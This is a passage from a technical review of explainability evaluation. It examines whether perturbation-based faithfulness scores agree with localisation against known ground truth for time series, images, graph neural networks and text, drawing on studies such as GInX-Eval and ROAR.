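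Baer and colleagues write that sensitivity and localisation can diverge systematically, and for ResNet they do. The study does not show that a perturbation score generally ranks classes in the opposite order to localisation, because the order depended on the network, the replacement value and the attribution method. A researcher with real data would not know which case applied.

The agreement on InceptionTime is also weaker evidence for the proxy than it looks. For integrated gradients on trends of different amplitude, AUC-PR′ is 0.45 for class 0 and 0.59 for class 1, which suggests that the attributions for class 0 are somewhat worse. The degradation scores with zero replacement are −0.01 and 0.72, which suggests that the attributions for class 0 are worthless.

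The way the classes were built may explain this. Damaging the pattern in a class 1 series makes it weaker or shorter, and so more like class 0. Damaging the pattern in a class 0 series makes it weaker still, which should not switch the network's prediction to class 1. Class 1 should therefore get the higher degradation score even if the attributions for both classes are equally good. The scores for InceptionTime with zero replacement mostly match this expectation. ResNet's scores look more like those of a network that assigns damaged patterns to class 1.

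On this reading, both networks show the effect that Baer and colleagues proposed for real data. Which class can get a high score depends first on how the network classifies an altered series, and then on the attributions. Replacing the whole planted window and recording which class each network predicts would test this directly.

### What the correlations pool

For each dataset and class, Baer and colleagues also calculated the Spearman correlation between the two scores, which measures how consistently one rises with the other. The correlations range from −0.18 (class 0, sine waves of different amplitude) to 0.291 (class 1, sine waves of different length). Since each correlation covers only one class, the reversal between classes cannot explain these low values.

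It is less clear which values they correlated. According to the figure caption, they computed the correlations "per observation" and then averaged them. Each test series has six AUC-PR′ values, one for each pairing of a network with an attribution method, and twelve degradation scores because there are two replacements. Read literally, the caption means they correlated these values within each series and averaged the results over series. The correlation would then measure how well the degradation score identifies the better-localised attributions for the same input.

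But that version would also compare attributions of different networks. For class 0, ResNet has lower AUC-PR′ than InceptionTime but higher degradation scores, which would lower the correlation. For class 1, ResNet scores lower on both, which would raise it. A low correlation for class 0 might therefore reflect a difference between networks more than a failure to distinguish good attributions from bad ones.

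They may instead have correlated the scores across series, separately for each network and method, and then averaged the correlations. The result would show whether a given method's better-localised attributions also get higher degradation scores. Neither analysis tests whether the degradation score, averaged over a test set, can rank attribution methods.

### Ranking methods on the same data

The appendix values allow a rough check of method rankings. For each network and each of the six datasets without level shifts, one can average the values over the two classes and see which attribution method ranks first on each score.

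With zero replacement, the same method ranks first on both scores in five of six datasets for InceptionTime and three of six for ResNet. One of the InceptionTime matches depends on a lead of less than 0.001 in AUC-PR′. With Gaussian replacement, the counts are four and three. Choosing at random among three methods would produce a match in two of six datasets on average.

The degradation score worked better for choosing a method than for comparing classes. This would be expected if the main problem is the network's uneven reaction to the two classes, which affects all three methods alike. But the evidence is thin, because it covers only three methods and 12 trained networks, and on ResNet the two scores identified different best methods half the time.

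### How much of the disagreement comes from the design?

In the datasets where the classes differ in length, Baer and colleagues removed 30 steps from each class 0 series and 60 from each class 1 series. If the attribution is perfect, removing the least relevant steps first replaces a quarter of the background in a class 0 series and two-thirds in a class 1 series. Any harm from replacing so much background lowers the score for class 1.

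The larger budget can also help class 1. Suppose the network's confidence falls to zero once the ten most relevant steps are removed and stays there, while removing the least relevant steps first doesn't lower it. Confidence is then zero for 20 of the 30 removals for class 0 and 50 of the 60 for class 1, so class 1 gets a higher average gap. The net effect of the unequal budgets is hard to predict, but it cannot explain the whole reversal, because in the datasets that vary amplitude both classes lose 60 steps and the two scores still point to different classes for pulses, sine waves and trends.

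The edges of a level shift are enough to determine its amplitude and length. Baer and colleagues think the attribution methods concentrated on these change points, which would reduce the overlap with the window and limit the effect of removing single steps. For level shifts of different length, AUC-PR′ averages 0.01 for class 1, which is about chance. If the networks used only the edges, this score penalises attributions that correctly showed what the networks used.

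The other shapes have a milder version of this problem, because the mask treats every step in the window as equally relevant. In the datasets that vary amplitude, a pulse with A = 1 exceeds half the noise's standard deviation at 23 of its 60 steps, while a pulse with A = 2 does so at 33. For trends, the figures are 30 and 45. A class 1 window therefore contains more steps where a network could detect the pattern. This may explain some of class 1's advantage in localisation, regardless of the quality of the attributions.

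The replacement values were also less neutral than they seem. Zero is the mean of a standardised series, but it need not be a typical value. Before standardisation, a series with a 60-step level shift of A = 2 has an expected mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.4. If each series was standardised separately, its background would lie around −0.57 and the shifted part around 0.86, so zero would be typical of neither.

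Gaussian replacement has a similar problem. The replacement noise has a standard deviation of 1, but standardising this series reduces the standard deviation of the background noise to about 0.71. The replaced steps are therefore noisier than the background they are meant to imitate, and they also have a different mean.

None of these choices is unusual for a perturbation test. Researchers working with real data would face the same difficulties and be less likely to notice them. Baer has since released the xaitimesynth package, which other researchers can use to vary the choices one at a time.

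### A forecasting study with more agreement

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a perturbation score on real data and localisation on data with planted features, for largely the same methods. The models predict future values of a series instead of its class, so the problem of replacement values resembling one class does not arise in the same form.

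The paper introduces IB-Forecast, a forecaster that produces its own explanation. It first separates out each channel's level, scale and usual seasonal pattern. It then divides what remains into short patches, selects some of them with a binary mask, which serves as the attribution, and bases the rest of the forecast on those patches alone.

On real data, they measured fidelity as comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, calculating both from shifts in the forecast. They deleted or kept as many inputs as the mask had selected. For IB-Forecast, they replaced deleted values with values predicted from the seasonal pattern. The datasets were ETTh1 and ETTm1, which record the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers, and Weather, which records readings from a weather station.

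Their planted data consist of four-channel windows of 96 steps. They planted an event that affects the future in about half of the channels. In the "pulse" version, the event is a six-step bump. The "decoy" version adds a weaker, noisier copy of the bump elsewhere in the same channel, and the mask of correct positions excludes the copy. In the "trend" version, the event is a 24-step ramp. They used the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the planted positions were recovered.

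The table compares the two sets of results. Occlusion, integrated gradients, ExtremalMask, Dynamask and TIMING all explain IB-Forecast after it has been trained. ExtremalMask and Dynamask optimise a mask, and TIMING is a version of integrated gradients for time series. PatchDecomp and TFT are separate forecasters that explain their own predictions. The TIMING results shown are for its default settings.

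| Method | Fidelity, ETTh1 | Fidelity, ETTm1 | Fidelity, Weather | Recovery, pulse | Recovery, decoy | Recovery, trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast mask | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| TIMING | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Dynamask | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
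| ExtremalMask | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| PatchDecomp | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Random | −0.68 | −0.55 | −0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TFT | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The IB-Forecast mask comes first in every column. Among the methods applied to that model after training, occlusion has the best recovery on all three kinds of planted data and the best fidelity on the two transformer datasets. Across all nine rows, the rank correlation between fidelity on ETTh1 and recovery on pulses is 0.53. This is higher than any correlation in the classification study, but it was calculated from averages for whole methods, which are less noisy than scores for single series.

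IB-Forecast's top result is partly due to its design. Once the level, scale and seasonal pattern are fixed, patches outside the mask cannot affect its prediction, so keeping only the selected patches should nearly reproduce it. Zheng and colleagues also chose a replacement value that matches how the model treats an unselected patch. IB-Forecast's lead in localisation depends on the measure. On pulses, PatchDecomp has an area under the precision curve of 0.76, compared with 0.47 for the IB-Forecast mask, because the mask tends to select extra patches around each event.

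Lower in the rankings, the two kinds of score can differ sharply. PatchDecomp recovers pulses almost as well as the best method but has negative fidelity on both transformer datasets. TIMING has much better fidelity than a random ranking but recovers planted positions at about chance level. The two kinds of score come from different datasets and separately trained models, so either method may do better on one kind of data than on the other.

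Even an exact attribution can get a modest fidelity score. DLinear, a simpler forecaster, predicts with weighted sums of past values, so its attributions follow exactly from the weights. Its fidelity is 0.39 on ETTh1 and 0.84 on Weather. Zheng and colleagues explain that its forecast depends on inputs across the whole window, so no small set of them can reproduce it. The score therefore partly measures how concentrated the model's evidence is.

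The decoy data also show how a faithful attribution can localise badly. The training parameter β controls how strongly IB-Forecast is pushed towards a sparse mask. With β = 0.1, the mask mostly avoids the decoy and recovery is between 0.85 and 0.88. With β = 0.02, the model selects the decoy, so recovery falls to between 0.09 and 0.36, far below chance. The mask still correctly identifies the patches the model used.

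The adopted configuration for the real datasets in the table uses β = 0.02. Other settings differ from those in the planted experiment, so the masks for the real datasets may or may not include patches that only echo the true cause. We can't tell from their high fidelity, because a model that relied on such an echo would also react strongly when it was removed.

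## Do the two kinds of score agree on images, graphs and text?

Baer and colleagues had to assume that an accurate network relied on the pattern planted in the time series. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this assumption for images in *AttributionLab* by setting a network's weights by hand. They had seen a trained network ignore part of what they planted, and wanted to be certain which pixels their network used.

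On images and graphs, the two kinds of score range from perfect agreement to exact reversal. Work on graphs has done the most to test directly whether the true explanation gets a better perturbation score than a wrong one. The evidence on text is much more limited.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

Each image in the main experiment shows four patches on a dark grey background. Every patch has its own colour, but about half of its pixels, chosen at random, have the background colour. The network has to name the colour with the most pixels.

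Its first layers detect the four colours. For a target colour with red, green and blue values R, G and B, the detector computes

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2),

where r, g and b are the pixel's values, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and I_R(r) is 1 if r equals R and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only when all three values match. Later layers count the detected pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the four counts into probabilities. Pixels of the winning colour therefore raise its probability, pixels of the other three colours lower it, and background pixels do nothing. The ground-truth mask gives these pixels the values 1, −1 and 0.

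Such a network ignores any colour it was not built to detect. Trained networks often respond to unfamiliar inputs in unintended ways, so Zhang and colleagues added channels that switch on at any pixel that is neither a target colour nor background. Random connections carry this signal into the counting layers, where it disturbs the counts. The perturbation tests replace pixels with black, which has this effect even though it looks almost the same as the background, whose red, green and blue values are all 20.

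Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by how well they matched the mask, and again by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n. These are the Spearman correlations they give between each perturbation ranking and the ranking by the mask:

| Perturbation score | With unpredictable responses | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

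They conclude that perturbation scores become unreliable when the altered image contains something the network has not seen. The pattern is plausible because an insertion test starts from a black image, the most unfamiliar image this network can receive, and the order of insertion matters most near the start. A deletion test starts from the intact image, which becomes unfamiliar gradually.

With just eight methods, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, and only the correlation for Sensitivity-n, at 0.81, does. The difference between 0.02 and 0.42 could easily arise from a few methods changing rank.

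### Problems with the reported correlations

The paper's correlations also don't match the ranks in its appendix. Recalculating them from those ranks gives −0.36 for insertion, −0.19 for deletion and 0.02 for Sensitivity-n with unpredictable responses, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without them. Unfamiliar colours seem to reduce agreement in both the published and recalculated correlations, and seem to reduce it more in the recalculated ones.

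However, the two conditions use different rankings as the truth. With unpredictable responses, the ranking counts only pixels that support the winning colour, while without them it counts every pixel that affects the decision, whatever the sign of its effect. This matters a great deal for some methods, such as DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by passing differences in output back through the network. DeepSHAP usually found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

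The deletion test ranks the eight methods in exactly the same order in both conditions. Its improved agreement with the mask therefore comes entirely from the change in the truth ranking. One can check the other scores by using a single truth ranking for both conditions:

| Perturbation score | All relevant pixels: with | All relevant pixels: without | Supporting pixels only: with | Supporting pixels only: without |
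|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.50 | 0.76 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Deletion | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The check is approximate because each truth ranking was measured on only one of the two networks. Even so, the choice of mask matters far more than the unpredictable responses. Without those responses, only insertion improves noticeably, and only when the mask includes all relevant pixels.

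It is also unclear how the two networks differed. The appendix describes the second network as free of the unseen-data effect, but also describes its colour detector as keeping the extra channels and remaining susceptible. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much of the disagreement unfamiliar inputs cause, but better evidence that the two kinds of score can disagree even when we know exactly what a network uses.

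### Why a known network does not guarantee agreement

Part of the disagreement comes from how Zhang and colleagues measured the match with the mask. They used an F₁ score, which combines precision and recall. Their precision is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls inside the mask, much like relevance mass accuracy. Their recall is the mean absolute attribution of the pixels inside the mask, after scaling the attributions to lie between −1 and 1.

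This score depends on the values of an attribution as well as on their order. Suppose the mask contains 100 pixels that all affect the model's output equally, and two attributions are zero everywhere outside it. The first gives every pixel in the mask the value 1, so its F₁ is 1. The second gives one of them 1 and the other 99 only 0.1. Its precision is still 1, but its recall is about 0.11 and its F₁ about 0.20. Insertion and deletion would give both attributions the same score, because both rank all the pixels in the mask above the rest.

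Another difference comes from the softmax, which takes raw pixel counts as input, so a lead of ten pixels over another colour gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. In the network without unpredictable responses, if the first ten pixels inserted onto the black canvas all have the winning colour, that colour's probability rises from 0.25 to more than 0.999. It stays high as long as the colour keeps its lead, so the order of the remaining pixels hardly matters.

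For deletion, suppose the winning colour has 3,000 pixels and the runner-up has 2,500. Removing slightly more than 500 pixels of the winning colour brings its probability close to zero, so the test result doesn't show whether the attribution has found the other 2,500 or so. The earlier proof that the best perturbation score implies perfect localisation required the effects of separate removals to add up. They add up in the pixel counts but not in the probability, which is what the tests measure.

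The mask and the perturbation test can also give different results for the background. In the network with unpredictable responses, integrated gradients ranked first on both insertion and deletion but seventh of eight by the mask. Zhang and colleagues report that with a black baseline it gave random positive and negative values to the background. These values count as errors when scored against the mask, but the perturbation test also turns background pixels black, which changes this network's output. An attribution method and a perturbation score that use the same replacement value may therefore agree on the importance of pixels that are irrelevant in the original image.

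In a simpler version of the experiment, the two kinds of score agreed almost completely. The images were black and white, and the network counted the white pixels and returned the remainder after dividing the count by a fixed number, 30 by default. Across 11 entries, including a random and a constant attribution, the correlations with the ranking by the mask were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-n.

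Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the perturbation scores for this network because removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged. They altered one pixel at a time and counted a success whenever the output changed from one step to the next. They point out that the number of successes equals the number of white pixels altered so far. The white pixels are also the ground-truth mask, so the adapted insertion and deletion tests measure localisation directly, and their high correlations provide little evidence about the usual versions.

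### True explanations of graphs that score badly

A graph neural network takes a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and often predicts a label for the whole graph. An explanation is usually a subgraph. In synthetic data, the experimenter can attach a small pattern of edges, called a motif, that determines the label. For molecules, the known explanation may be a chemical group.

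Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, tested whether such known explanations do well on a common perturbation score. They gave the network only the explanatory subgraph and calculated

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |p(yᵢ | explanation of Gᵢ) − p(yᵢ | Gᵢ)|,

where N is the number of graphs, Gᵢ is a graph, and p(yᵢ | ·) is the probability that the network gives to its true label yᵢ. A score of 1 means that the explanation alone preserves that probability. This is a version of the sufficiency score for text.

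Five of their six datasets have known explanations:

- BA-2Motifs and BA-HouseGrid are synthetic.
- MUTAG and Benzene contain molecules.
- MNISTbin represents handwritten digits as graphs.

On all of these except Benzene, the true explanation had a faithfulness of only about 0.5. On BA-2Motifs, a random explanation had the highest score. On MNISTbin, the highest score went to an explanation that marks every irrelevant edge as important and every relevant edge as unimportant.

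Amara and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. They plotted the network's internal representations of toxic molecules in MUTAG alongside its representations of the explanations for those molecules. The isolated explanations lay closer to the non-toxic molecules, and the network classified them as non-toxic even though they were valid toxic fragments.

The same behaviour could produce a score near 0.5. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, and the network is almost always confident and correct about whole graphs. If it assigns every isolated explanation to the same class, the probability of the true label falls from about 1 to about 0 for half of the graphs and stays near 1 for the rest. The average score is then about 0.5, even if every explanation is perfect. Baer and colleagues proposed a similar account for time series.

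The number of edges that each explanation keeps also affects the comparison. The true explanation covers about 24% of the edges in MNISTbin, so its reverse covers about 76%. A network is more likely to give its original answer when it receives most of the graph. In MUTAG, the true explanation covers about 4% of the edges, so testing it alone means discarding nearly the whole molecule.

Amara and colleagues discarded edges in two ways, either deleting them or setting their weight to zero. The three best explanations differed between the two on every dataset except Benzene. The ranking therefore depends partly on a technical choice unrelated to where the explanation lies in the graph.

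### Fine-tuning before the test

To fix this problem, Amara and colleagues removed a fraction of the edges from each graph, starting with the most relevant, and fine-tuned the network on the altered training graphs so that it could adapt to them. They then measured its accuracy on test graphs altered in the same way. They repeated this for fractions from 10% upwards. Their GInX score is 1 minus the accuracy, so a high score means the removed edges carried information the network could not replace.

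On BA-HouseGrid, where a small house or grid shape determines a graph's class, fine-tuning separated the true explanation from its reverse. Accuracy dropped sharply once 10% of the edges were removed in the true order, but removing edges in the reverse order did not lower it at all. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell in both cases, so fine-tuning corrected a clear error in the original test.

It was much less successful at distinguishing the true explanation from a random one. On BA-HouseGrid, a gap was still visible because random removal began to reduce accuracy after 20% of the edges had gone. But Amara and colleagues report that, on every dataset with known explanations except Benzene, removing edges at random reduced accuracy about as much as removing them in the true order.

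They suggest that relevant edges depend strongly on one another, so removing a few causes much of the damage that removing all of them would. For example, a house motif has six edges. If one removes each edge of the graph with a probability of 20%, the chance that all six survive is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so random removal breaks about three-quarters of the houses. A score that depends mainly on whether the motif is broken does not easily separate an explanation that finds every edge from one that finds a single edge.

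This weakness also limits what the repaired score can show about attribution methods. GradCAM, integrated gradients, occlusion and two other methods scored below random removal, which Amara and colleagues take as evidence against the methods. That evidence would be stronger if the true explanation had clearly outscored random removal, but it usually didn't.

Fine-tuning also changed how the methods ranked. Before fine-tuning, gradient-based methods and occlusion outscored GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, two methods designed for graphs. Afterwards, the order was reversed on every dataset except Benzene. A researcher could therefore choose a different attribution method for graphs depending on which version of the test they used.

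### Removing only a few edges at a time

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) studied three common scores. The first is how far the predicted probability falls when the explanation is removed, and higher is better. The second is how far it falls when only the explanation is kept, and lower is better. The third is the first minus the second.

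They give a mathematical example of how these scores can fail. A large random graph contains, with probability q, a cycle that passes through every node. The label is 1 if the cycle is present, and the classifier is accurate on normal graphs but returns 0 for any graph with unusually few edges. The cycle is the correct explanation. Removing it changes the prediction from 1 to 0, as it should, but keeping only the cycle leaves so few edges that the classifier also returns 0. Each drop averages q over all graphs, so the difference between them is 0. Naming the entire graph as the explanation would give a difference of q, since keeping all of it changes nothing.

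Their fix is to alter less of the graph. They remove a random 10% of the explanation's edges rather than all of them. In the test that originally kept only the explanation, they also keep a random 90% of the other edges. They average the results over 50 random draws. The altered graphs therefore resemble the network's training data, and the network itself stays unchanged, whereas GInX-Eval fine-tunes it.

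To test the scores against the correct explanation, Zheng and colleagues made altered copies of it, removing between 0% and 90% of its edges and adding between 0% and 90% of the edges outside it. They then correlated each score with edit distance, the number of edge changes between a copy and the correct explanation.

The graph experiments used four datasets and two standard graph networks, GCN and GIN. In BA-2motifs and MUTAG, the network labels whole graphs. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are large trees with small cycles or grids attached, and the network labels individual nodes. The signs in the table are set so that 1 means perfect agreement with the truth and −1 means that worse explanations always scored better.

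| Dataset | Network | Removing the explanation | Keeping only the explanation | Difference | Difference after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | GCN | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Tree-Grid | GCN | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | GCN | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.19 | −0.28 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Cycles | GIN | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
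| BA-2motifs | GIN | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG | GIN | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Before the repair, agreement depends on the dataset and the network. It is strong on BA-2motifs but close to zero or negative for most scores on Tree-Cycles. On MUTAG, the same scores work well for GIN and poorly for GCN. After the repair, agreement is almost perfect in seven of the eight cases.

The exception is GIN on Tree-Grid, where every score ranks the copies in the wrong order before and after the repair. GIN's test accuracy on this dataset is 97%, higher than GCN's 94%, which counts against Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that GIN generalises poorly when labelling its nodes. GIN may instead reach the right labels without relying on the grid edges in the expected way. The perturbation scores might then describe the network correctly even though they contradict the mask.

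### How demanding was the comparison?

Each correlation in the table comes from an easy test. For each share of added false edges, Zheng and colleagues computed the correlation across six levels of missing true edges, then averaged the results. The correlations therefore show whether a score falls as an explanation loses true edges, but not whether it falls as the explanation gains false ones.

This omission matters because fidelity scores tend to be better for larger explanations. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the whole input graph would earn the best possible score and that their repair does not solve this, so they compared copies with the same share of false edges. Real attribution methods are harder to rank than these copies because they differ in the size of their explanations as well as in the true edges they miss.

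Zheng and colleagues also made the task easier by sampling ten candidate explanations for each combination of missing and added edges and using the mean scores. The candidates were altered copies of one correct explanation, so they lacked the systematic errors of real attribution methods, such as a preference for edges near the centre of a graph. A correlation of 1.00 under these conditions does not mean that the score would correctly rank two methods on one molecule.

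Two graphs show how badly the original scores can do on that harder task. For each graph, Zheng and colleagues compared the correct explanation with one at an edit distance of 10 from it.

| Dataset | Explanation | Removing it (higher is better) | Keeping only it (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) | Difference after repair (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | correct | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.024 | 0.167 |
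| BA-2motifs | wrong | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.042 | −0.095 |
| MUTAG | correct | 0.619 | 0.627 | −0.008 | −0.211 |
| MUTAG | wrong | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.727 | −0.296 |

The wrong explanation does better on all three original scores for both graphs. The margins are tiny on BA-2motifs, but on MUTAG the wrong explanation's difference score is better by more than 0.7. BA-2motifs was the dataset where the original scores agreed best with the truth on average, so a strong correlation between averages doesn't rule out a wrong choice on a single graph.

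The repaired scores rank the correct explanation first in both graphs. Zheng and colleagues chose the graphs to illustrate the problem, so these cases don't show how often either kind of score is wrong.

The repair also depends on altering each graph very little. Zheng and colleagues varied the share of explanatory edges removed from GCN's inputs and found that the two kinds of score agreed less as the share grew. On Tree-Cycles, the removal score began to rank worse explanations higher once the share exceeded about 20%. Zheng and colleagues could identify a suitable share because they knew the correct explanations. A researcher with real data could measure how much the altered graphs resemble the originals, but that wouldn't directly show whether the score ranks explanations correctly.

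### Testing explanations through new training

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that a high fidelity score does not guarantee that an explanation reflects the process that generated the data. They therefore evaluate graph explanations without removing edges, by training a new network to rely on the explanation and measuring how well it performs on a different kind of graph.

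Training penalises the network when its output is sensitive to nodes outside the explanation. The network is then tested on graphs that differ in a chosen property, such as molecular weight or the number of motifs. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage change in class-averaged accuracy compared with a network trained without this guidance.

The experiments covered 11,200 trained networks on two synthetic datasets, in which triangles or pentagons determine the label, and two molecular datasets. With GAT, another standard graph network, guidance from the true explanation improved accuracy in all 32 tabulated combinations of dataset, property and training group, by between 0.01% and 10.58%. In the direct comparisons on triangles and MUTAG, the true explanation helped more than any of eight attribution methods.

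These gains probably overstate the typical benefit, because Zhang and colleagues report, for each training group, the largest improvement among the three remaining groups of graphs. The largest of three noisy differences would usually be positive even if guidance had no effect. Even so, on a dataset of molecules containing fluoride and carbonyl groups, true explanations reduced the accuracy of GIN for two of the four training groups.

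The score can also fail to distinguish methods for reasons unrelated to their attributions. Before training, Zhang and colleagues looked for a connected pattern that each method highlighted often. For triangles, they required the pattern to have at least three nodes, and the result was often a path of three nodes. Such paths occur throughout the graph, so every node was marked as important and there was nothing left to penalise. As a result, many methods scored zero.

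The study does offer indirect evidence about perturbation scores. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to use the true explanations, then tested those explanations for faithfulness. The scores were high on all four datasets and close to the maximum on the two molecular ones. In GInX-Eval, true explanations scored about 0.5 on most datasets, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different formulas and networks. The training penalty also makes the network less sensitive to the nodes that the faithfulness test removes, which partly explains the high scores. Still, the results show that a correct mask can get a high perturbation score when training has made the network depend on that mask.

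### Text

Text has no obvious equivalent of the background pixel. Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it can introduce a new meaning. Zhao and Aletras found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency often gave real attributions no better scores than random ones, but this test does not require knowing which words mattered, so it cannot measure localisation.

A minimal pair is two texts that are identical except for one controlled change, so any difference in how the model processes them must come from that change. This gives researchers a known answer to test an attribution against. They could check whether the attribution highlights the changed words, and then whether it gets a better perturbation score when it does.

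### The comparisons side by side

The perturbation scores faced tasks of very different difficulty, from telling a correct explanation from its exact reverse to ranking eight real methods.

The failures on easy tasks are the more informative results. On MNISTbin, a score ranked a reversed explanation above the true one, so it cannot be used on that dataset to show where the important features are. The repairs remove some of these failures, but researchers have mostly tested the repaired scores on baselines and corrupted copies rather than on competing attribution methods.

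| Data | Source of truth | What the score had to do | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, classification | Planted patterns | Identify the class with better attributions | Pointed to the wrong class in five of eight datasets |
| Time series, classification | Planted patterns | Track localisation within each class | Correlations from −0.18 to 0.29 |
| Time series, forecasting | Planted events, with fidelity measured on other data | Rank nine explanations by their average scores | Correlation of 0.53 for one pair of datasets |
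| Black-and-white images | Hand-set network | Rank 11 entries, using adapted scores | Correlations from 0.94 to 1.00, largely by construction |
| Coloured images, with unpredictable responses | Hand-set network | Rank eight methods | Stated correlations from 0.02 to 0.65; from −0.36 to 0.02 when recalculated |
| Coloured images, without unpredictable responses | Hand-set network | Rank eight methods | Stated correlations from 0.42 to 0.81; from 0.43 to 0.76 when recalculated |
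| Graphs, five datasets | Known motifs and chemical groups | Recognise the true explanation | Faithfulness of about 0.5 on four datasets |
| The same graphs, after fine-tuning | Known motifs and chemical groups | Tell the true explanation from its reverse and from a random one | Separated it from its reverse, but clearly from random only on Benzene |
| Graphs, four datasets and two networks | Known motifs and chemical groups | Rank corrupted copies of the true explanation | Correlations from −1.00 to 1.00 |
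| The same graphs, altering few edges | Known motifs and chemical groups | Rank corrupted copies of the true explanation | At least 0.99 in seven of eight cases, −1.00 in the other |
| Text, word attributions | Assumption that real attributions beat random ones | Tell real attributions from random ones | Correct in 39% of cases for comprehensiveness and 35% for sufficiency |

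## Does correcting for distribution shift restore agreement?

Altering part of an input may change a model's output even if that part did not matter, because the altered input is unlike the training data. A perturbation score measures only the total change, so it cannot separate this effect from that of removing a part that did matter. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared removal in attribution order with random masking and found that both effects contribute to the fall in output.

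Researchers have tried to correct for distribution shift by retraining the model, disguising the removal, adjusting the model's output or making the alteration very small. It is mostly unknown whether these corrections bring perturbation scores closer to localisation, because researchers have usually checked them for consistency and seldom against known feature locations.

### Retraining after removal

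Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

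Their correction is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR computes attributions for every training and test image and replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy is taken to mean a better attribution.

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on three photograph datasets, training five new networks for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, whatever share of the pixels was replaced. They also did no better than an edge detector that ignores the model. Two methods clearly beat random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares gradients from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients.

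Some researchers accepted such results without questioning them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied ROAR to eight methods on a dataset of small photographs and concluded that integrated gradients did not highlight the most important features well. The comparison required retraining 120 networks, and doing the same on ImageNet would have taken too much compute.

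ROAR passed one test with known features, on very simple data. Each input had 16 features, of which four were informative about the label, and the model was linear. Hooker and colleagues used the worst possible ranking, removing the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

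However, the original model in this test probably did use the "uninformative" features. Hooker and colleagues generated the inputs as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

where the label depends on whether z is positive, a is non-zero only for the first four features, and η is noise that all 16 features share. This noise is about ten times as large as the signal. A least-squares model can use the other 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it. Its ideal weights are proportional to

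a − d(a·d)/(d·d + 0.01),

which is almost never zero for those 12 features.

Replacing the features that the model subtracts to cancel noise with their mean lowers its accuracy, because the model relied on that subtraction. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. ROAR agreed with the ground truth here because both reflect which features carry information about the label, but neither shows which features the original model used.

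### Why retraining changes the question

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the attribution explains. They argue that if its accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. A conclusion is harder to draw when accuracy does not fall.

Suppose each photograph contains two cues, each enough to identify the class, and the original network uses only the first. A perfect attribution for that network ranks the first cue highest. When ROAR removes that cue and trains a new network, the new network learns the second cue and accuracy does not fall, so the attribution gets the worst possible score. ROAR measures how much information remains for a network of this kind to learn, which depends on the data and the training procedure as well as the attribution. The fine-tuning test for graphs has the same problem to a lesser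 degree, because it starts from the original network's weights.

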